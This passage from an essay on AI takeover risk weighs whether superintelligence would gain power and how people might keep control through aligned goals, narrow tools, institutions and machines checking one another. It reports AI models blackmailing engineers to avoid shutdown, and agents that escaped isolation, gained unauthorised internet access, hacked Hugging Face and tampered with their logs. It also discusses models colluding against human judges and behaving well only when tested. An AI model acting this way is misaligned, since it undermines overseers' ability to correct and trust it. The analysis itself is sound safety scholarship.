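Bostrom also argues that spreading through much of the reachable universe takes surprisingly little ability, and that humanity already has enough. But he is describing a patient singleton with no opponents, whereas a machine still trying to gain power would have billions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between solving technical problems and acting effectively among others who respond. Anyone who proposes a takeover scenario has to explain why the machine would be good at both. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is extremely hard,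 but it doesn't involve opponents who adapt to what the mathematician does.

### Does more intelligence bring more power?

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), says he thinks Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis points out that brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth gave no animal anything like human power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people compare to mice. Davis asks what would follow if the relation were more like that of an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but little power over them.

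*Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* replies that Davis confuses intelligence with brain size. This is fair, but a weaker version of his point still holds. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals became much cleverer without gaining much power over the planet, and then humans gained an enormous amount in a short time. If power comes in jumps like this, nobody can predict how much a given gain in intelligence would bring. Machines might become far more intelligent than people without gaining much power, or a small further gain in intelligence might give them a great deal.

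Davis also accuses Bostrom of treating superintelligence as virtually omnipotent, able to outwit the united efforts of eight billion people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that people are far from omnipotent yet have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and that an AI would need only the same kind of advantage over people.

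The two sides also disagree about speed. Davis argues that running faster only saves time, since a machine ten times slower can do the same things if its owner waits ten times as long. MIRI replies that saving time is what makes a fast machine dangerous. A mind that worked a million times faster than a person's could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. The slower side in a war or a commercial race can't get the extra time it needs.

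MIRI's reply is convincing for contests that consist mostly of thinking. MIRI acknowledges that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, the resources to build it might matter more than the speed of thought. It also imagines sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, and suggests that this person could conceivably become dominant. Most of the advantage would come from the technology. A chip engineer who arrived in 1026 with only her knowledge would find no electricity, no pure silicon and nobody who could make her tools.

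Human politics is another reason for doubt, because the cleverest people seldom rule. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of other Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. They understood the bomb far better than any politician, but they had no authority over its use. Rulers generally owe their position to votes, armies, money or birth, and they can hire clever people.

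This makes it unlikely that a machine would gain power just by being somewhat more intelligent than the most intelligent person. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that exceeds people in intelligence by as much as people exceed mice, since no person has ever had such an advantage over the rest. It also shows that power over people depends on getting many of them to cooperate. A machine would have to persuade, pay or threaten them, or find a way to do without them.

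### Intelligence or culture?

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance over other animals to culture more than to individual intelligence. People learn from one another so well that each generation inherits more tools and techniques than anyone could invent in a lifetime.

Henrich supports this with the fate of explorers who were intelligent but lacked the cultural knowledge to survive where they were. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived. The explorers had learned to eat nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha ate, but did not prepare it in the way that made it safe. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

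Experiments with apes and small children fit this account. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as copying a solution that someone had just demonstrated. The average scores were:

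| Type of task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 68 percent | 68 percent | 59 percent |
| Social | 74 percent | 36 percent | 33 percent |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at understanding the physical world, but about twice as good at the social tasks. If general intelligence were the main difference between people and other apes, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

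The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. Two-year-olds are also still developing, and older children far outperform apes on physical problems. Henrich can answer that older children do so largely because adults have taught them, but part of the reason may be that human brains take longer to mature.

Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about the same question. One argued that people 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but were closer to chimpanzees than to modern people in what they could do. Another replied that those people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. But they did so using clothing, fire and stone tools, which people learn to make from each other.

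Culture and intelligence probably both matter. A chimpanzee raised among people does not learn to run a farm, so an animal needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit much from culture. But the comparison with gorillas then supports a different conclusion from the one Bostrom and Russell draw. A person alone and without tools is no match for a gorilla. People dominate gorillas because they work in large groups and inherit what earlier groups learned.

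### Machines that share what they know

A lone superintelligence might therefore be less powerful than the comparison with gorillas suggests, but a superintelligence need not be alone. One participant in *Superintelligence 8* argued that if better ways of passing on culture made people powerful, even better ones should make machines very powerful. Machines can copy skills exactly, as Kurzweil stressed, and their training data already contains much of human culture.

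Machines could also be very numerous. If models reached expert level, OpenAI's computers alone might do the work of millions of researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that states, companies and branches of government can check each other's power only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". A group of that size could conceivably do so, even if each member were no cleverer than a good human researcher.

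Machines have already cooperated without being told to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave security tests to about 1,200 agents, each isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access they were not supposed to have and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Millions of copies of one model are not the same as a civilisation, though, because they tend to share the same blind spots. A thousand copies may all miss what one person from a different background would notice. People can also learn from machines in a way that gorillas cannot learn from people. A government, for example, can use AI to strengthen its defences. This protection weakens if machines' work becomes too complicated for people to follow. A machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be that complicated, although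 a computer could still check it.

### Conquests as precedents

The Spanish conquests in the Americas look like better precedents than the fate of gorillas, because the conquered were human. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. If small groups could overthrow empires of millions, a machine with a much larger advantage might seem able to do the same to the modern world.

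These stories leave out the disease, local allies and civil war that helped the Spaniards. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in the summer of 1520 and killed a large part of his force. Smallpox then swept through the city and killed the new emperor. When Cortés returned, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Aztecs fought alongside him. Pizarro also found local allies, and he arrived just after a civil war between Atahualpa and his brother. An epidemic had probably already killed their father. Steel, horses and guns helped the Spaniards, but had not been enough on their own to hold the Aztec capital.

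The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean are a cleaner test, since the peoples they fought had long lived with the same diseases. Under Afonso de Albuquerque, they captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with small fleets and better naval guns. But they failed to take Aden in 1513, and they mostly controlled ports and sea routes rather than the kingdoms inland, where their naval advantage gave them much less power.

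A machine could look for allies as Cortés did, and it would easily find people who hated their government or wanted to be rich. The role of local allies is the most worrying lesson of the conquests, but it is also a reason not to credit everything to the conquerors' superiority, since the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for fighting. A machine that people can unplug also starts in a much weaker position than the conquerors, who had bodies and could march, eat local food and hold a fort.

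### Power over computer networks

Hacking is the one of Bostrom's superpowers that machines have come closest to having. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on a test in which AI models tried to take control of a simulated company network without human help. The network was well protected, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

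GPT-6.2 Astra's attack typically took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models had to form hypotheses, test them and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public versions might refuse to help. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to respond to an intruder. It was small, with no real users or cloud services, and a configuration error gave the models better access at the start than AISI intended. The test therefore shows great technical skill but is weak evidence of how the models would do against active defenders. Bostrom's standard, exceeding the rest of the world's combined ability at hacking, is far higher. Chan and colleagues also expect attack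 and defence to keep pace better in computing than in fields such as biology, because AI can speed up both.

Even complete mastery of hacking would give a machine more power to disrupt than to rule. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, wrecked roughly a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It showed that software can destroy machinery in a guarded building, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on enriching uranium. A machine could do much more damage, and it might win real concessions by threatening to cut off electricity or hospitals. But to govern, it would have to get people to obey it day after day, even after they had started to rebuild their networks without it.

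Money has similar limits. One participant in the reading group worried about an AI that traded shares well enough to own a large part of the world's wealth. Another answered that people would close the stock markets rather than tolerate this. Wealth on a computer consists of claims on other people, which have value only while courts, banks and governments honour them. Another participant worried more about an AI that ran a shipping business, because it would already know how to move things around in the physical world.

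### Factories, energy and human labour

AI systems run on chips, which come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. The most advanced chips need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and most come from factories in Taiwan. Data centres need electricity and cooling, and people run the power stations, repair the cables and replace the parts that fail. An AI that killed or disabled humanity today would probably stop working soon afterwards.

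Better ideas would not remove this dependence quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments take time and someone has to set up supply chains for specialised materials. They also note that AI might speed up robotics and so automate chip production. Once robots could mine, build and repair everything the machines needed, people would lose much of their bargaining power. No such robot economy existed by the end of 2026.

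If a machine depends on human labour, people are well protected against it getting rid of them at once, but much less protected against it ruling them. Every human ruler has depended on his subjects for food, taxes and soldiers, and many have still ruled for decades. Their subjects could have stopped working, but each would have had to trust that the others would stop too. A machine that controlled communications could make it harder for people to agree to stop, and one that paid good wages might face little resistance.

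The remaining protection therefore depends less on whether machines need people than on whether people could act together in time. A government that could cut the power to any data centre within an hour would be in a strong position. But if its hospitals, banks and army all relied on one of those centres, cutting the power there would do the country serious harm.

### Could one system pull far ahead?

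Bostrom's singleton needs a lead that nobody else can close. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* compares greater intelligence to a potion, discovered by one company, that makes its employees work ten times as fast. The paper says the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. This probably overstates what a fast company could do, since it would still need customers and have to obey the law. But the condition about leaks is important, because AI developers have not kept their leads for long.

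In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, easier AISI network test. According to AISI, it succeeded in three of ten attempts at an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Within weeks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed the test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a difference within the margin of error.

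The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models anyone can download trail the leading closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. AISI cautions that the estimate does not show whether these models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

A few months can still greatly change what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from the same company in the same year, but one always failed on AISI's hardest network and the other always succeeded. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In that time, one side might go from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

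A simple calculation shows when he would be right. Suppose two companies have the same number of chips and share nothing, and one fully automates its AI research three months before the other. As in Chan and colleagues' model, the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. The table gives the leader's efficiency as a multiple of its rival's, for different returns to research effort (r):

| Months since the leader automated its research | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
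|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 17 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 10 times |

The lead becomes large only if progress accelerates, and even then it stays modest for the first year. During that year the rival could steal the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy more chips. A tenfold efficiency advantage would also not be decisive against rivals who together had ten times as many chips. But if progress accelerated much faster than in this model, or the leader kept its progress secret, the others might have no time to respond.

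Military dominance may be even harder to achieve. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the fear that AI could make nuclear deterrence useless by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or building a perfect missile defence. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. Others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

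States might act before this question is settled. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that leaders who feared a rival's "strategic monopoly" might take preventive action. The prospect of a decisive lead could then start a war before any state had one.

Having a decisive lead also doesn't mean using it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and it did not conquer the world. It had few bombs at first, and many Americans would have opposed such a war. A machine might not face either constraint. If a government did use AI to dominate the others, people would still be in charge, though perhaps very few of them. Rendall and colleagues note that the machine itself would dominate only if it escaped their control.

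Machines could also take the leading role without a singleton. People have never had a single ruler and constantly compete and fight with one another, but this has not given gorillas any say over what happens to their forests. The short leads of 2026 are therefore good evidence against one machine suddenly seizing the world, but much weaker evidence against machines as a group gaining power over people. Unlike gorillas, which cannot get one group of people to protect them from another, people could use some machines to hold others in check, for as long as the machines they relied on did what they were asked.

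## Could people keep authority over machines more capable than themselves?

Nobody has a proven way to keep authority over machines far more intelligent than people. People might build machines whose goals include keeping humans in charge, rely on tools that have no aims of their own, direct machines through institutions as they now direct experts, or have machines check one another. (Merging with machines would help only those who merged.) These methods have different weaknesses, so they would probably work better together than alone.

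They matter only if machines might otherwise take control, and it isn't obvious why a machine would want to.

### Why a machine might seek control

The usual answer combines two claims from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His "orthogonality thesis" holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. A brilliant machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. He allows a few exceptions, such as a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

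Bostrom illustrates the point with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be very good at planning his week around it.

Bostrom's other claim, "instrumental convergence", is that agents with very different final goals will often pursue the same intermediate goals. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. If people might switch the sand-counter off before it finishes, it has a reason to stop them, even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power. People also use land and energy that it could use for counting.

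Even a machine with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still seek more resources to check the number again and again, as long as doing so didn't set back any other goal it had.

These claims prove less than people often think. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. Bostrom recognises that instrumental convergence depends on circumstances. A machine with powerful rivals, or with no easy way to gather resources, may do better by leaving other people's property alone. But a machine that cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it could gain more by doing something else.

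*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve the needs of organisms, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may well be true of animals, but it isn't reassuring about human control of machines. Evolved values mostly favour the organism and its offspring, and Chalmers points out that machines that evolved by reproducing would not be especially likely to defer to people.

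### Would a superintelligence think better of its goals?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal.

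Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A program that considers only the positions on a Go board is no danger to anyone. If a program realises it could win by killing its opponents, it is already considering more than the board, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it could not also ask whether winning at Go is worth a life.

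The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a machine could question its goal but would probably not change it (Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). The only standard it has for comparing goals is its present goal. If a paperclip maximiser considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge each option by how many paperclips would result. It would switch only in unusual cases. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that offers the maximiser 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the new goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if it doesn't. The maximiser would then switch because doing so leads to more paperclips.

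Such a machine could understand human ethics and not care. Häggström says ethics would restrain it only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. Even then, if the true morality demanded as much pleasure as possible, a machine might replace people with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

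Chalmers traces the same disagreement to David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values, and Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be moral. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view but isn't certain.

Häggström's reply refutes the idea that a superintelligence would have to become benign. It is less convincing as a description of real machines, because it assumes that a machine has one clear final goal to protect. Häggström admits that this assumption makes his reasoning slightly circular. People don't seem to have such a goal, and models that learned from human writing may not have one either. A machine with muddled goals might change them after reflection, but nobody could be sure how they would change.

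### Machines that want people in charge

If a machine will protect whatever goals it has, its makers need to give it good ones before it becomes powerful. Chalmers suggests making machines value human survival and well-being, or obedience to human commands. Both are hard to get right even in theory. A machine that wanted to satisfy people's values might find it easiest to change those values, while one that wanted the same things as people might compete with them to get those things.

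Developers who train a machine, instead of programming it by hand, also control its values only indirectly. They choose what to reward and then see what values the machine develops. Good values in one machine also may not survive in its successors. Chalmers gives the example of an emergency in which a machine has to build a more powerful one immediately, with no time to get the new machine's values right.

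Chalmers therefore recommends going slowly. Developers could give the first machines a strong aversion to building successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. They could also keep early machines inside a simulated world and tell them as little as possible about people. Chalmers accepts that a simulation could not hold a superintelligence. A machine is useful only if people can observe it, and anything they observe can influence them, so it could work out how to persuade them to let it out. He thinks simulation would be more useful for machines near human level. AI companies instead train models on huge amounts of human writing and connect many of them to the internet.

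*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports an August 2025 talk in Las Vegas by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Hinton expects intelligent AI agents to develop two subgoals very quickly, staying alive and getting more control, so he thinks developers should make AI care about people as a mother cares for her baby. He says a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one.

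He repeated the proposal at a later conference in Toronto, where he said developers should stop thinking of AI as an executive assistant. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*.

A baby can get its mother out of bed by crying, but she decides what it eats, where it lives and whether it has an operation. If Hinton's plan worked, machines would treat people well, which would be far better than extinction, but the machines would be in charge. Human mothers give up their authority as their children grow up. But one of Hinton's slides said that AI should want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential", which suggests that people would never become capable enough to take over.

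To keep the final say, people would need machines that obey them even when the machines disagree. Such obedience can conflict with caring about people. If people chose a disastrous policy, an obedient machine would help carry it out, while a caring one might prevent it. Requiring obedience also doesn't settle which people the machines would obey.

### Does training change how machines behave?

Developers use alignment training to make a model's goals and behavior match what they intend. Recent experiments suggest its effects can carry over to situations very unlike the training, although much better with some methods than others.

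In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Its Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would correct this. In one approach, the model advised a user who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, instead of facing a dilemma itself. Learning to give good advice reduced the model's own misconduct on the test to about zero.

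Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents about the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude also helped, as did training on stories in which AI systems behave well. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a public summary of the work, says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test.

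In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing the character their developers intended, then gave them identical alignment training. Models whose documents described different characters could end up with different values, so the earlier documents affected what the models learned from alignment training.

The blackmail may be weaker evidence of instrumental convergence than it seems. Anthropic thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, the models were mostly imitating stories rather than working out that they needed to survive, and better training text could fix the problem. That might not be enough for a more capable model, which might still reach the same behaviour by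 reasoning.

Passing one kind of test also doesn't show that a model will behave well everywhere. Alignment training might change its behaviour only in situations that resemble the training or the test. A company that wants to rely on a machine's values needs them to hold in situations nobody thought to test, including ones in which the machine could get away with disobeying.

### Tools without ambitions

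If a machine had no goals beyond its task, people could stay in charge without the machine wanting them to. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks superintelligent abilities could come in this form. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform particular tasks. Some would develop new systems, so the collection could learn to do almost anything without any single machine having a plan for the world.

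Drexler's simplest example is translation. A translation system is finished once it has translated the sentence. Greater intelligence might produce a better translation, but it would not give the system a reason to seize a power station. Drexler supports this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a superintelligence can have a small goal. He argues that instrumental convergence applies only to goals without limits on their scope and duration.

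This answers Bostrom's 32 paperclips example well. The machine in that example has a limited target but unlimited time and materials for checking that it has met the target. A system that has to finish by Friday within a fixed budget has much less reason to keep acquiring resources.

Drexler thinks people could handle much larger projects in the same way. A single agent told to cure cancer might steal money or kidnap people for experiments. But medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, planning experiments and comparing proposals. Different systems could do these jobs while people decided which trials to fund and allow. Medical research already works roughly like this, and the law requires human oversight of much of it.

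Chalmers agrees that such tools might be a useful first step but doubts the arrangement would last. Limited systems may turn out to be less capable than general ones. Even if they aren't, someone will probably create machines with a full range of human abilities eventually, if only by emulating a brain, and others will then enhance those machines.

Commercial demand is another reason for doubt. Drexler himself describes a system with internet access and orders to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a share price would fall, then crash a power grid to make it fall. Most businesses would not want this, but plenty of people would like a machine that simply makes them richer. AI companies already sell agents that work unsupervised for hours, although most of their assignments have a definite end.

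Drexler is probably right that a highly capable machine need not be ambitious. He can't show that nobody will build ambitious machines, and he accepts that AI services would make them easier to build. He answers that people would by then have equally capable systems to advise and defend them.

### Owners, officials and experts

Authority does not require superior intelligence, since people without expert knowledge have long given orders to people who have it. Shareholders appoint managers who understand the business better than they do, and elected ministers direct engineers, doctors and generals.

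Generals are the most instructive case because they have the means to take over. In April 1951 President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who had publicly opposed his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur knew far more about commanding armies than Truman did, but he gave up his command. Another general was ready to replace him, and the army took its orders from the president. In Chile in 1973, the commanders of the armed forces acted together to overthrow the elected president, who had no comparable force to send against them.

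Several things usually keep experts in their place, and they carry over to machines to different degrees.

- **People can judge results.** A patient who can't follow her surgeon's reasoning can still tell whether she can walk afterwards. This works for machines too, and sometimes better, since a computer can check a machine's proof line by line. It works badly for an economic plan whose results will take thirty years to appear.
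- **Experts are replaceable.** A company can switch to another AI model. But if every available model has the same fault, switching won't help, and in time there may be no people left who can do the work.
- **Experts have something to lose.** They want to keep their salaries, reputations and freedom. Owners can retrain or delete a machine, but the threat matters only if the machine cares about it and can't prevent it.
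- **Experts are people.** Most of them share ordinary moral beliefs and have families who live under the same laws. A machine may have neither.

Robin Hanson has argued that it matters more for machines to obey the law than to share human values. People do live peacefully beside neighbours whose values they dislike. Chalmers replies that machines with different values and much more power would have little reason to obey human laws, and that their own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants. Chalmers has the stronger argument once machines can ignore the police. Until then, Hanson's approach is promising, because it is easier to check whether a machine broke a rule than to find out what it values.

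The size of the difference in ability also matters. A minister and her scientific adviser are both human, and she could follow most of his reasoning if he took a day to explain it. No institution has ever had to direct an adviser as far above its members in ability as they are above mice.

Drexler still expects leaders to keep control of strategy. The need for speed may force them to let machines steer missiles or trade shares, but strategic plans usually develop over months or years. If a machine can make excellent decisions, it can also offer excellent options for a person to choose from. Even in an emergency, he writes, a leader could scan the list and make "a quick, gut choice".

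A leader who chooses from a machine's list of five plans keeps her authority on paper, but if she can't tell what any of the plans would do, the machine has most of the power. Drexler suggests that developers could train AI advisers to describe costs and risks accurately rather than to win the leader's approval. This would help a great deal if someone could check the descriptions. Leaders might also gradually stop choosing for themselves, and they would then lose control even if every machine obeyed them.

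### Machines that check one another

If people can't check a superintelligent adviser, another machine might be able to. In one proposal, two AI agents debate a question by taking turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the more useful information (*The Challenge of Value Alignment*, 2021). The judge doesn't have to discover the flaw in a bad answer, because the opposing agent has a reason to point it out. This assumes that a true objection will usually convince a person more than a clever false one.

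The obvious danger is that the machines will cooperate against the judge. Drexler thinks people could prevent this fairly easily. Machines can collude more readily if they are few and similar, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. He would therefore use many different systems with conflicting tasks, some to propose answers and others to criticise them. Each would see only the information it needed, and none would remember earlier cases. A single honest critic could then expose a deception.

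The benefit of using several critics depends heavily on how much they differ. Suppose each of ten critics has an even chance of noticing a hidden flaw in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, they will all miss it half the time, as often as a single critic would.

Experience so far is not encouraging. The AI agents that coordinated outside their assigned task in 2026 also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. There were many of them, but they came from a single company, so they lacked the variety that Drexler calls for. Chan and colleagues write that reliably using AI to oversee AI is an unsolved problem, and that recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

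Variety may be hard to get because only a few companies build the leading models, and they train them with similar methods on much of the same text. Even a perfect critic could only warn people, who would still have to understand the warning and have the power to act on it. Hinton expects the guards to be machines that care about people, since he thinks only they could protect humanity from machines that don't, but the guards would then hold the real power.

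### Yudkowsky and Soares against Drexler

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think none of this would work. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers train a machine until it behaves as they want, but they don't write its goals, and it may end up with different ones from those they intended. They point out that evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, but people later invented sweeteners with no calories.

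A superintelligence whose wants were just as unintended would have the reasons Bostrom describes to take the resources that people live on. It would also hide its intentions until it was sure to win, so people would get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence. Hinton has also called for a ban, though he is less pessimistic. He said in Toronto that he "optimistically" put the chance of AI causing human extinction over the next 30 years below 15 percent.

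In a report published six years before their book, Drexler rejects the scenario they describe, in which a new superintelligence faces people who have nothing comparable. He expects people to have superintelligent services for planning and security before anyone builds such an agent, so its abilities would not give it an overwhelming advantage.

The two sides disagree most about whether people could trust those services. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect the services to have the same hidden faults as the agent, because they come from the same kind of training. Drexler's proposal doesn't require each service to be trustworthy, provided that the services have narrow tasks and differ enough to expose each other's deceptions. He is right that a system of many checks can be safer than any of its parts, but AI companies have not built the system he describes, and many are building general agents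 instead.

The comparison with evolution seems too pessimistic, because nobody was checking evolution's results and deliberately correcting them, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found a fault, tried several remedies and measured which ones carried over. It is hard to be nearly certain that such work will fail, but good behaviour on a test may not carry over to other situations, so it is equally hard to be confident that it will succeed.

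It is harder to say whether developers would get a second attempt. The models that blackmailed fictional engineers in tests were too weak to gain from doing so in reality, and Anthropic had time to correct them. Developers can keep learning this way as long as machines show their faults before they are strong enough to exploit them. If a later model behaved well only because it recognised the test, developers could not learn from its perfect score how it would behave elsewhere.

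## Could people lose the leading role without any machine seizing it?

People could lose the leading role even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. They would hand over tasks one at a time, usually for a good reason, until human decisions made little difference. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could become irreversible without a sudden takeover or a machine that wants power. Butler's letter of 1863 described something similar, but Kulveit and colleagues explain in much more detail why people who depend on machines might lose their influence.

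### Three systems that need people

Their argument starts with why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately control them by voting, complaining and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems have never been able to run without people. An employer who needs skilled workers has to offer them decent pay, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy and willing. If machines could do the same work, employers and governments would have less reason to look after people, even if no law changed.

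People earn most of their income by working, and companies make what those people want to buy. Earlier machines took over only some kinds of work, but AI could compete with people at nearly everything they do with their minds. A company that kept its human staff when machines were cheaper would lose business to one that didn't. As wages became a smaller part of total income, companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

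Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while people's share of its income fell to a fifth of what it had been. People would have twice the income but much less say over what the economy produced, so their disempowerment would be relative. It would become absolute if they could no longer get what they needed, perhaps because machine-run companies outbid them for land and electricity.

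Culture has depended on people to pass it on, so a custom that ruined everyone who adopted it would usually die out. AI systems can now write stories, recommend them and keep people company, and they may increasingly write for one another. Ideas could then spread because they suited the machines and the companies running them, whether or not they did people any good. I think this is the most speculative part of the argument, since people can still ignore what machines write. But someone who talks mostly to an AI companion will get many of her opinions from it.

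States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government, and the armed police and soldiers in the city did not fire on them. A ruler with automated police would not have had to worry that they might disobey. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could let someone seize or consolidate power with less human support.

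Changes in one system could speed up changes in the others. Companies that grew rich by using AI could spend more on lobbying for laws that favoured AI, and on media that made those laws popular. Governments might accept the laws because they feared falling behind other countries. People can usually correct one system through another, for example by voting for a minimum wage when employers pay too little, or by going on strike when a government won't listen. If their influence weakened in all three at once, they would have fewer ways to recover it.

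Aligning each machine with its owner would not solve this problem. If competing companies each used a perfectly loyal AI lobbyist, every lobbyist could serve its company well while people as a whole lost influence.

### What happens to a state that taxes wages?

The United States government, for example, gets most of its money from people who work. According to the Congressional Budget Office, federal revenue was about $4.9 trillion in the 2024 fiscal year. Individual income taxes supplied $2.4 trillion, payroll taxes $1.7 trillion and the tax on company profits about $530 billion. Wages make up roughly two-thirds of reported personal income. If they also account for two-thirds of individual income tax, taxes on wages, including payroll taxes, come to about $3.3 trillion.

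American workers earned about $12.4 trillion in wages that year, so the federal government took about 27 percent of them. It taxes company profits at 21 percent. Suppose that machine-run firms replace workers and that the lost wages become taxable profits, with everything else unchanged:

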